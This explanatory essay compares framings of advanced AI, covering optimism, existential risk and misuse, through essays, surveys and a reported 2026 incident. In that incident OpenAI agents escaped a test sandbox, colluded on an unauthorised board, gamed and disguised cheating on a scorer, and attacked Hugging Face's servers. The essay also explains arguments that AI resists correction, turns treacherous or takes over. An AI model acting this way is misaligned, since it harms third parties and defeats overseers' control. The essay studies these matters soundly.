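# Public framings of advanced AI: capability optimism, existential risk and misuse

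## What a frame is, and the three framings in outline

Public argument about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly takes three forms. Some people present the growing abilities of AI systems as a great benefit to science, the economy and national power. Others warn that systems far more capable than people could end humanity or take away its control over the future. A third group points to the people and companies that already use AI to do harm. Researchers call these forms of argument framings. A framing emphasizes some aspects of a subject over others, and so suggests what the problem is and what to do about it. People who use different framings often start from the same facts, but disagree about which matter most, who is to blame, and whether to build AI faster, hold back or police the people who misuse it.

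### Frames and their four functions

The sociologist Erving Goffman, in *Frame Analysis* (1974), used "frame" for the scheme of interpretation a person uses to work out what is going on in a situation. An onlooker sees a raised hand as a bid in an auction room but as a greeting across a street, because they bring a different frame to each. Goffman was writing about everyday experience, and later scholars applied the idea to politics and news, where people compete to supply the frame that others will use. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) draw on that literature in *Method, Mind, and Morality* to map AI frames on a large scale. They stress that framing is public and shared, whereas interpretation can be private. They also describe "framing contests", in which rival groups promote their own frames and attack the legitimacy of the others. Such a contest need not produce a winner. In the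 best-known model, which the management scholar Sarah Kaplan developed for disputes inside a single organisation, the parties may continue to disagree and postpone the decision.

Researchers commonly analyze frames using a list that the communication scholar Robert Entman published in 1993. Entman defined framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more noticeable in a text. This selection can define a problem, name its cause, judge it morally and propose a remedy. His example was the Cold War frame in American news. Reporters who used it picked out certain foreign civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as aggressors and recommended American support for the other side. A text may omit some of these four functions, and a single sentence may perform several.

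Emphasis can change people's choices without any false statement. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When the researchers said that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% of participants preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. When they said, just as accurately, that 400 people would die under that programme, only 22% preferred it.

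Political frames are rarely so neat, because people who frame an issue differently usually mention different facts as well. Anthis and colleagues retell how the recycling industry spent the postwar decades fighting the phrase "resource recovery". People used it for both recycling and burning rubbish, which hid the advantages of recycling without anyone having to lie. Recycling's advocates gained ground, without having to expose a lie, once they had shifted the talk to "resource recovery and recycling".

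A position described as a framing may still be true, and it should be judged on whether it is. Most framings of AI rest on factual claims and forecasts, which a reader can check or at least dispute. A framing's emphasis is harder to test, because an accurate account can still mislead through what it omits.

### The three framings

Capability optimism presents rising AI ability mainly as a source of scientific, economic and national benefit. Its proponents see delay as the problem, because cures could come late or rival countries could develop the technology first. They argue that governments should speed up development or at least not obstruct it.

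The existential-risk framing treats advanced AI mainly as a possible cause of human extinction or of a permanent loss of control over the future. Much of the argument concerns superintelligence, AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Proponents most fear a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes, and they argue that this could cause a catastrophe nobody intended.

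In the misuse framing, the main danger is people who use AI to do harm, for instance in cyberattacks, fraud or weapons-making. The system may be dangerous because it does exactly what its user wants.

Public debate often merges misuse with present harms, meaning damage from AI in ordinary use today, such as bias, job loss or surveillance. The two differ in intent. Someone who uses an image generator to make fake pornography of a colleague means to hurt that person. A bank whose lending software turns down too many applicants from one neighbourhood may mean no harm, and may not know that it is doing any. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) groups biased decisions with deepfake pornography and misinformation in a single "immediate risks" narrative. That grouping suited a test of whether talk of extinction draws attention away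 from nearer dangers (the distraction hypothesis). It is less useful for choosing a remedy, because police work and limits on access may stop a malicious user but do nothing about a biased product used in good faith.

### One incident under three framings

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI agents could hack. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, running programs and using other software. The agents got out of an environment that OpenAI thought was isolated and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or enter another company's servers, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it without outside help, and OpenAI realized only some days later that its own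 test was responsible. OpenAI had not known what its agents were doing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The fullest outside account of the agents' behaviour comes from the independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, nearly all from the week of July 7 to 13. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Many of these agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They began to cooperate on ways of cheating the automated scorer, and about 700 of them later joined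 the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents joined even after noting in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, although they accepted free use of its models, and they stand by their conclusions. Their report nonetheless covers the agents in much more depth than the company that ran them. As Greenblatt (2026) explains, the agreement with OpenAI covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated, but not how effective the company's safeguards had been. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response.

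Some observers emphasized how capable OpenAI's agents had proved when they broke into Hugging Face. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) quoted a July statement in which OpenAI spoke of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that models were becoming so capable that companies struggled to measure everything they could do, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face…*. This emphasis on capability can easily lead to a case for more AI. OpenAI argued that models with such skills could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", and added that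 no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. Both companies therefore wanted defenders to have stronger AI, though Delangue also called for openness.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". On this reading, the loss to Hugging Face matters less than the fact that hundreds of agents had coordinated for days on something nobody had asked of them, and their developer had not noticed. The investigation found considerable evidence for this reading, including the agents' attempts to disguise their cheating, but Greenblatt reports that the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the automated scorer.

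California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed OpenAI for the attack. On November 16, 2026, he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and had misled the public about safety. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and "only one of 80 known incidents". The suit alleges public nuisance, which is conduct that endangers the community at large. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The California Attorney General's Office (2026)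 also made an explicit moral judgement in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, writing that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from "OpenAI’s unsafe experiments".

The table sets the three readings against Entman's functions.

| Function | Proof of ability | Warning of lost control | Failure of company safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Attackers may soon have tools that defenders lack | Agents acted together outside their instructions, unnoticed | A company exposed the public to a dangerous product |
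| Cause | Rapid growth in what models can do | Developers cannot reliably control the systems they build | A culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety |
| Judgement | Serious, but also impressive | A narrow escape that it would be reckless to ignore | Unlawful, deceptive and unfair to the public |
| Remedy | Put capable AI in the hands of security teams | Hold back stronger systems until developers can control them | A court order to change practices and surrender profits |

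Only the last column comes entirely from one speaker. The other two are partly reconstructed, as one would expect from Entman's remark about incomplete frames. For example, the remedy listed under lost control is the usual one in the existential-risk framing, not a quotation from the investigators.

The sharpest dispute is over the cause, and it shows in the choice of verbs. The Straits Times wrote that OpenAI's agents "went rogue", while the Iowa Attorney General's Office, which joined other states in criticising the company, wrote that OpenAI "unleashed" the model. Bonta said at a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines", as Wells (2026) reported in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory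 had identified. His reply does not dispute the incident, but attributes it to a technical problem across the field rather than to one firm's decisions. Evidence about OpenAI's conduct could help settle the factual question of whether the attack was "entirely foreseeable", as Bonta maintains in the account of Huo (2026), *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. A verdict would not end the argument over which cause deserves the most attention, because that is a question of emphasis.

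### Where three framings are too few

California's case does not quite fit the misuse framing. Like people who warn of misuse, Bonta holds humans answerable for what AI does, but does not accuse OpenAI of wanting to attack Hugging Face. "Knowingly" in the lawsuit refers to awareness of a danger, and negligence of that kind falls somewhere between misuse and present harm. Someone applying the misuse framing strictly would worry instead about what a criminal could do on purpose with agents that did this much without being asked.

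Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues divide the field differently. Their 2024 article in *Nature Human Behaviour* distinguishes four narratives about generative AI, which produces text or images. The University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024) describes three of them. In the existential-risk narrative, the danger is systems beyond human control. Effective accelerationists favour rapid development because they believe that solving global problems is worth the risks, which they consider minimal. A narrative of "real, immediate societal risks" focuses on current threats, from deepfakes to AI's environmental effects. Anthis and colleagues list the fourth as "balanced risks", which suggests that it gives some weight to both near and distant dangers.

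The two schemes overlap but do not match. Effective accelerationism is a militant variety of capability optimism, and many optimists would reject the label. The immediate-risks narrative combines misuse, such as deepfakes, with present harms that involve no misuse, such as data centres' electricity use. The balanced position is coherent but has no place among the three framings. In *Understanding the impact of narratives about generative AI*, a summary published by one co-author's university, the Hertie School, Gilardi and colleagues also warn that narratives may serve commercial, political or other interests, and that dominant ones can skew policy and research at the expense of less-publicised concerns.

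Some subjects hardly appear in either scheme. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 about the stories people tell about AI. The scholars described a debate split between threat and "myopic solutionism", the short-sighted belief that technology will fix any problem. They found too few accounts of ordinary uses and of what people want from AI in daily life. The study records specialists' opinions from two years before ChatGPT and does not count published accounts. Still, an account of public debate that sorts everything into promise, catastrophe and crime will tend to omit the same subjects.

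Another difficulty is that speakers do not keep to one framing. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, combined capability optimism with corporate blame when she said of the Hugging Face attack that AI "can be a powerful tool for good, when harnessed safely", and in the next sentence blamed OpenAI for managing a security test badly. Bonta's complaint is even more mixed. It alleges that a company was negligent, but in passages that Boone quotes it also describes models that disregard instructions, cheat and "attempt to deceive monitors". Bonta also cites OpenAI's own finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. People who fear a loss of control make the same argument, but Bonta uses it to support a request for a court order against one company under state nuisance law. The two framings are compatible because a company that tests models carelessly is more to blame if those models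 are hard to control.

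## Capability optimism in its advocates' own texts

Capability optimists argue that nearly everything people want depends on intelligence, that intelligence has always been scarce, and that machines can now supply more of it. Three essays make this case at length. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023 on the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. All three men have a financial stake in AI, but they disagree about what it will do to jobs and how dangerous it is.

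### More intelligence as the remedy

Andreessen cites social science to argue that smarter people do better at almost everything, from work and health to raising children. He also writes that human intelligence has raised living standards by a factor of 10,000 over 4,000 years. Because AI will add to that intelligence, he expects it to improve whatever intelligence has improved, and he concludes that developing it is "a moral obligation". The social science supports this less than he suggests. Studies of intelligence compare people with one another, and part of what a smarter person gains, such as a better job, is an advantage over somebody else. Such studies cannot show what happens when everyone can use the same AI.

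Amodei asks how much extra intelligence helps with a given task, and how soon. He argues that it can add little when something else is in short supply, just as more pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes. His "powerful AI" would be smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, work unaided for days or weeks, and run in millions of copies, like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would still be limited by the speed at which cells grow, missing data, and laws and habits that change slowly. He therefore rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

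Altman relies more on feedback loops, in which AI helps researchers build better AI, income from AI pays for more data centres, and robots eventually build more robots. As companies automate the production of data centres, he expects the cost of intelligence to fall towards the cost of electricity. He also expects people to get used to these changes as they happen, writing that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes".

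### Science and medicine

Amodei's best-known forecast is that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological and medical progress into five to ten. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that together these drive more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of researchers make them, often repeatedly, which suggests to him that the discoveries depend on skill. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Since most such discoveries don't depend on one another, many AI systems could pursue them at once. Amodei guesses that AI could speed up progress at least tenfold, but doubts it could do so a hundredfold, because some experiments must follow others and each takes time.

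The results could include treatments for nearly all natural infectious diseases, a drop of at least 95% in cancer deaths, and a lifespan of 150 years. Amodei says he did not use a rigorous method to produce this list. He also infers skill from scientists' repeated success, which is open to doubt because a scientist who has made one great discovery attracts money, equipment and good students, and extra intelligence would not multiply those. His argument against the view that clinical trials will hold everything up is stronger. Trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and regulators approved the COVID vaccines, which worked very well, in nine months.

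### Economic growth

Andreessen makes the textbook economic argument about jobs. Machines let firms produce more with less, so prices fall. Customers spend the savings on other things, and the industries that supply those things hire the displaced workers. Wages also rise, because workers with better tools produce more and employers compete to hire them. He says people who expect mass unemployment commit the "lump of labour" fallacy, the assumption that there is a fixed amount of work.

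He then extends the argument to machines that can do all human work. He expects that prices would drop almost to zero, spending power would soar, and entrepreneurs would hire people and AI as fast as they could. But the textbook argument assumes that displaced workers can still do something an employer will pay for. Amodei accepts the argument only for a time. While AI does 90% of a job, he argues, people become more productive at the remaining 10%, and demand for that part grows. In the long run he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that "our current economic setup will no longer make sense". Altman expects "whole classes of jobs going away", but thinks a much richer world could afford policies that nobody can seriously consider today.

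Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises. They found that Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs but differ on whether the gains will concentrate in a few hands and whether the labour market will recover without government help. The two men also differ in how much they value stability relative to a change that benefits people on average.

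### Competition with China

Andreessen calls Chinese dominance in AI the technology's "single greatest risk". He says the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a way to control its population and intends to export that model. He wants the West to drive AI into its economy "as fast and hard as we possibly can". A year later, in *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) named bad government policy as the greatest threat to start-ups and called American technological supremacy a political issue "on par with any other". The White House used the same language in the title of its 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*.

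Amodei also wants democracies to lead, but sees no strong reason to think AI naturally favours them, because it also improves propaganda and surveillance. He proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that secures its own supply of chips, delays its adversaries' access to them and builds military superiority. It would then offer AI's benefits to countries that support it. The plan requires substantial government intervention, including export controls, and Amodei admits it would take "extraordinarily wise decisions". Neither essay examines at any length whether a race would push the leading side to cut corners on safety.

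The table applies Entman's four functions to the three lines of argument.

| Function | Science and medicine | Economic growth | Competition with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | People die of diseases that science could cure sooner | Scarce, expensive intelligence holds down living standards | An authoritarian state may come to lead in AI |
| Cause | Too few gifted researchers, slow experiments and slow rules | Panic, regulation and too little computing power | Beijing's ambitions and Western hesitation |
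| Judgement | A humanitarian triumph is within reach | Building AI is a moral obligation | AI-powered authoritarianism would be a disaster |
| Remedy | Let AI carry out research, not just analyze data | Build freely, cut prices and spread access | Race ahead (Andreessen) or lead a coalition that restricts chips (Amodei) |

Delay does some harm in every column, but the harm in the last column is of a different kind. A year's pause in medical research postpones cures by about a year, whereas a year's pause in a race might lose the lead permanently.

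### Acceleration as a duty

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who at first wrote under a pseudonym. He and his followers hold that the growth of intelligence and energy use follows from the laws of thermodynamics, and that people should speed it up. Andreessen adopted much of this language in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), where he called letting people die when AI could have saved them "a form of murder". A commentary in Fortune (2023) answered that the tragedies of the twentieth century had already shown the dangers of putting the machine in God's place. Dean Ball makes the milder claim, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, that techno-optimism is a duty to the ancestors whose tools made modern life possible.

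Matthew Barnett argues more carefully in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* (January 2026). He wants to accelerate AI so that the billions of people alive today get better medicine, more wealth and a greater variety of products. When opponents ask why he ignores effects over the next billions of years, he replies that hardly anyone asks this outside debates about AI, because in other decisions people accept that such distant effects are too hard to predict. This is a reasonable answer to someone concerned about future generations. But extinction would also kill everyone alive today, so Barnett's case still depends on a low estimate of that risk.

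### Winners, losers and lost control

Andreessen addresses the question of who gains from AI, which critics often accuse optimists of ignoring. He argues that the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to everyone, as Tesla did when it used an expensive sports car to pay for cheaper models. A Fortune commentary, *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), used similar reasoning against Matt Shumer, who had complained in a viral essay that very few people were shaping the future. It conceded that a handful of laboratories build the best systems, but argued that anybody can use them. Both replies address who can use the technology but not who owns it, although Andreessen remarks that selling cheaper cars made Elon Musk the richest man in the world.

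In *Three Observations* (February 2025), Altman writes that greater equality "does not seem technologically determined" and that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up". He suggests giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget" to spend on AI, though he thinks making AI as cheap as possible might be enough. Amodei worries more about poor countries. Income per head is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and he would regard it as "a terrible moral failure" if AI widened the gap. His "dream scenario" is 20% annual growth in the developing world, though he is much less confident about this than about medicine. He mentions a universal basic income for people who lose their economic role altogether, but suspects it would be only a small part of the answer.

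By 2026 people were talking of a "permanent underclass". Anish Acharya, a partner at Andreessen's firm, thinks that fear is exaggerated, according to 华尔街见闻's *a16z合伙人深度访谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of a podcast. He points out that many companies still compete at every level of the industry, and that the predicted collapse in demand for programmers and radiologists has not happened. This is evidence against a rapid collapse, but it doesn't show what would happen if AI could do all of their work.

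The advocates differ most over what happens if control fails. Andreessen thinks the question is confused. He writes that AI is mathematics and code, and has no goals "because it's not alive". He also asks what observation would prove the fear wrong, which is fair to ask of any forecast. But the later attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents weakens his claim about goals. The attack was far from extinction, but it shows that software need not be alive to act against its makers' wishes. Apart from China, the only AI risk Andreessen accepts is misuse, which he would address with existing criminal law and AI for defenders.

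Amodei deliberately leaves out loss of control because his essay describes a world in which "everything goes right". He took up the dangers in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, and by the autumn of 2026 he was calling on the industry to slow down. In his 2025 essay, Altman argues that researchers should first solve alignment, which means getting AI to act on what people really want over the long term, and that companies should then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He gives no plan for what to do if alignment remains unsolved. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was reassuring readers about a future that would by default go badly.

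Altman has since become more cautious about safety and bolder about capability. According to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026), he said on a podcast released on December 6, 2026 that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", and he predicted nanobots, a space elevator and a cure for the common cold. He also asked governments to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence and how fast companies may pursue recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops ever better AI without human help. He called this a hard conclusion for a "natural-born tech accelerationist". In a Chinese transcript, 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), he also criticized AI companies for in effect offering the public material plenty in exchange for its freedom and its say over the future, which he said amounted to life as a happy pet.

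In 209 podcast conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic, Koçak and colleagues found that the two sides disagreed about forecasts and about cause and effect, such as how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure, but rarely about current facts. The sample comes from a single podcast, but the finding suggests that new evidence could still affect the debate.

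### The evidence by the end of 2026

Altman predicted in June 2025 that systems able to "figure out novel insights" would probably arrive in 2026, and in mathematics they did. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859, was proved with AI in November 2026. GeekRadar reported that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, in papers dated December 4. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong that month, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025.

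Prices have also fallen about as fast as optimists said they would. Altman wrote in *Three Observations* that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about thirteenfold a year. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

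Mathematics, however, is the field where Amodei's limiting factors matter least. A proof needs no cell cultures or patients, and a computer can check it. The economic results are more modest. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. Evidently, factors other than writing code were also limiting releases. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%.

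Altman conceded in August 2026 that AI was changing the world more slowly than he had expected, according to the headline of 虎嗅's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese version of a long interview. In December he said that AI might even lower measured GDP by making things cheaper, while ordinary people live much better. This is possible, but it would make the forecast harder to test, because weak growth figures would no longer count against it.

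### Is it hype?

Some critics regard the optimists' essays as sales talk. Disconnect, a blog critical of the technology industry, noted that Andreessen's firm had been among the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency and suggested that it needed AI as its next story. Even the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please! called Altman "hardly a disinterested observer". These interests are a reason to check the two men's claims, but they cannot show that the claims are false. Andreessen likewise questions his opponents' motives when he dismisses AI safety researchers as people "paid to be doomers". *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (Pedersen, 2024) defines AI hype as sensationalized or exaggerated description, which can express dread as well as awe, so optimists are not the only ones open to the charge of hype.

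Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* is full of promises, but it also mentions lost jobs and warns that a small misalignment multiplied across hundreds of millions of users can do great harm. He gives these points only a few sentences, and none of them changes his forecasts. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) criticized the essay and took its thesis to be that "AI is all upside", which overstates its optimism.

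Optimists cite sales figures to answer the charge of hype. According to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI's revenue grew by 200–300% in 2025 and Anthropic's by around 800%, and Anthropic then tripled its revenue in a single quarter of 2026. Tripling every quarter would multiply revenue about eightyfold in a year, and no company could sustain that for long. According to a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI disputes, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion by the end of November 2026, roughly unchanged in two months. Sales on this scale are good evidence that customers find AI useful now, but they have little bearing on whether it will cure cancer.

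### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with both these optimists and people who fear extinction. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet rather than to "a separate species". They argue mainly that AI will spread slowly. A laboratory may improve a model within months, but companies must then turn it into products, people must learn to use them, and organizations must change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, until they redesigned their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, which would give people time to adapt and keep control. They would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than take drastic steps against a hypothetical superintelligence, because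 such steps could concentrate power.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later restated their view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explaining that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They also warned readers against adopting their view merely because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them. Equally, the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 do not refute their view, which is a theory about how fast technology spreads. The gap between coding activity and software releases is what one would expect if that theory were right. The historian Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, likewise finds that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

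Critics have attacked the idea from opposite directions. The writer Audrey Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, objects to the label and contrasts it with the title of the pair's 2024 bestseller, *AI Snake Oil*. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, and do it better. If it will, no jobs remain. He sees no reason to expect a limit, since companies can pay people to record themselves doing any task and then train a model on the recordings. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that even fully capable systems take time to spread. That reply is weaker if AI can also do the work of introducing such systems, including redesigning a company's procedures and managing other AI systems.

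In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously, but denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. According to 华尔街见闻, Acharya believes that AI is so far only helping people do research faster, and that the data do not point to runaway progress. If he is right, the framework still holds. Altman's request for limits on self-improvement suggests that he doubts it will hold for long.

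## Existential risk in its advocates' own texts

Optimists and people who fear human extinction both expect AI to exceed human ability, perhaps soon, with enormous consequences. They disagree about whether people will still be in control afterwards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the standard argument for the fear in *Superintelligence* (2014). Later authors have kept most of his reasoning but ask governments for much more than he did.

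### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the claim that AI will not stop at the human level. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the case on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Its example is the board game Go, where programs went within a year from never winning a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Go is a favourable case because its rules are fixed and a program can practise against itself millions of times, which nobody can do with a company or a war. The mathematical results of 2026 extend the pattern to a far more open subject, though one where a computer can still check the answers.

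Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In his best-known example, an AI in charge of a paperclip factory turns the whole Earth into paperclips because it has no other aim. The thesis shows only that bad goals are possible, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that they are likely. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a model until its answers score well, rather than writing goals into it, and many different goals could produce the same scores. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured people who liked sweet food because sugar gave them energy. Their descendants invented sweeteners that provide almost none. One weakness of the comparison is that developers constantly inspect their results and plan corrections, which evolution could not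 do.

Bostrom doubts that people could always switch off and fix an AI with the wrong goals. If they could, such an AI would be a nuisance rather than a threat. His reason is "instrumental convergence", the idea that whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will usually do better if it keeps running, keeps its present goal and gains money, computers or influence. The system therefore has a reason to resist correction, even if it doesn't hate people or love power. Researchers call a system that accepts correction "corrigible", and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a system more capable than its supervisors will be corrigible.

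Bostrom adds that a system too weak to win a conflict has reason to behave well until it is stronger, so good behaviour in tests may prove little. He calls the later change in behaviour a "treacherous turn". This makes the argument hard to test, because both good and bad behaviour fit it. Some evidence could still distinguish sincere from strategic good behaviour. For example, the worry would be much weaker if models behaved equally well whether or not they believed anyone was watching.

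Competition gives developers a reason to go ahead despite the risk. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much care to take. Taking more care slows a team down but makes disaster less likely if that team wins. Extra teams and greater hostility between them can raise the danger. Better information can raise it too, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to take less care. The model assumes that whoever finishes first gains a decisive advantage. If several companies can prosper side by side, coming second is a smaller loss and the pressure to rush is weaker.

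Some people who fear AI conclude that careful developers ought to win the race. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep the option of a plan in which safety-minded companies build dangerous AI first, use their lead to make it safer and release it as late as they can. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is functionally the same as a nationalist race for dominance. In both cases, people who think of themselves as the good guys speed up to stay ahead of the bad ones. The plans differ in what the winner would do with the lead, but Alexander's works only if the leading company knows when to stop and its rivals do not speed up in response.

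Loss of control is also not the same as extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so a process that destroyed the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to kill everyone. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander and others published in April 2025, a superintelligent AI secretly infects nearly everyone with engineered diseases in 2030, triggers them with a chemical spray and hunts down the survivors with drones. The story shows that such a mechanism is imaginable, but not how likely it is. The existential-risk framing covers both loss of control and extinction, so the distinction matters little to many advocates.

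### From research to prohibition

In 2014 Bostrom mainly wanted more research. He compared humanity to "small children playing with a bomb" and hoped that talented people would solve the control problem before anyone built a superintelligence.

In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to "pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's best model. According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), the letter attracted more than 30,000 signatures and strong criticism from people who work on AI policy. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and Elon Musk, who launched his own AI company the same year. No leading laboratory paused. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the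 letter asked for too little. He wrote in *Time* that governments should shut down all large training runs and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories, who included Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, did not ask anyone to stop doing anything, so they demanded less than those who had earlier called for a pause.

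Advocates' demands became much stronger in 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares called for an international ban on developing superintelligence, with inspectors monitoring even small collections of advanced chips. In October the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence, which demands "a prohibition" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work is safe and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. Altman and Amodei were not among the initial signatories. The next month, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argued that halting the race would require coordination among all relevant companies and governments.

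The table applies Entman's four functions to these texts.

| Text | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* (2014) | A superintelligence with the wrong goals could take control | Intelligence does not bring good values, and control is unsolved | Humanity is not ready | Solve the control problem first |
| Pause letter (March 2023) | Developers cannot understand or control their own systems | A race between laboratories | Unelected technology leaders should not decide this | A pause of at least six months |
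| Extinction statement (May 2023) | AI could cause human extinction | None given | As serious as pandemics and nuclear war | A "global priority", with no details |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) | Superintelligence would kill everyone | Training produces goals that nobody chose | An insane gamble | An international ban enforced through chips |
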